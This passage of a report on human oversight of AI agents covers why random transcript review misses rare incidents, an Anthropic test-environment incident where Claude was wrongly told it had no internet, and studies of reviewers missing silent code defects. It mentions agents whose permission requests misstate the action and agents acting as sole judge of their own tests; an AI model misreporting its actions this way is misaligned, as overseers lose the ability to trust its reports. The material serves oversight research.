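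Ordinary sampling would probably have missed the incidents. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs. If six of them were involved, four in the most serious incident and one in each of the others, a person who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening one:

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04

Searching every transcript for signs of internet access did not depend on luck. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine before the first run would probably have shown that the description was false. Both methods test the claim itself, without requiring anyone to judge whether the model behaved well.

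This account comes from the company responsible, and outsiders have not confirmed all of it. Its admission that the staff were mistaken is more credible because it is unflattering, though admitting a mistake also looks better than admitting to knowingly taking a risk. Anthropic says it will monitor test environments more closely and tighten its oversight of outside firms, but it has not yet shown what difference these changes make.

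### What helps a reviewer

Listing an agent's assumptions is the remedy that researchers have tested most directly. Participants in the web studies liked these lists, and some used them to find errors, but in the controlled comparison the lists did not help people catch more errors. A list can include only what the agent, or the person who wrote its instructions, recognised as an assumption, and someone still has to test each one. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet connection, but this was false.

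Direct access to the records gives a reviewer an independent source, as the browser did with the pizza order, but access alone may not be enough. Everyone in the third web study could open the original sites, and they still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. One likely reason is the habit of accepting an automated result without checking it, which the simulator studies found in pilots. Another is that checking a whole task can take as long as doing it. An agent's request for permission is also one of its own reports, so if the request misstates the action, the reviewer approves something other than what the agent will do.

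Tests that the agent did not write keep it from being the only judge of its own work, but they are not enough. In the programming study, the researchers supplied the checks, and every silent defect passed them. Some participants asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues think this can work if people understand what the tests cover and what they leave out. No study here compared agent-written tests with reviewer-written tests on the same code, so their relative value is unknown.

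Participants did best when they checked something they had thought of themselves. One noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it, and found the defect. When participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, compared with 2 of 36 otherwise. They also spent longer on the defects they caught, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those they missed. These figures don't prove that telling people to write their own tests would work, because the participants chose what to do and the better programmers may have made better choices.

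Other ideas remain proposals. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show which requirements the passing tests did not check. Shi and DiFranzo want a pause just before any action that is hard to reverse, with a separate check against the authoritative record, such as the airline's own price and booking rules. They argue that constant requests for approval would be worse because people stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a reviewer would not be enough by itself.

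Feedback may be a simpler remedy than a new interface. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done after the first three programming tasks. Participants had fixed 28% of the silent defects in those tasks, and they fixed 51% in the next three. More of their checks dealt with the task's requirements, though they did not check more often. Practice with the interface could account for part of the rise, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. Participants' confidence in the code they got wrong stayed almost as high as before.
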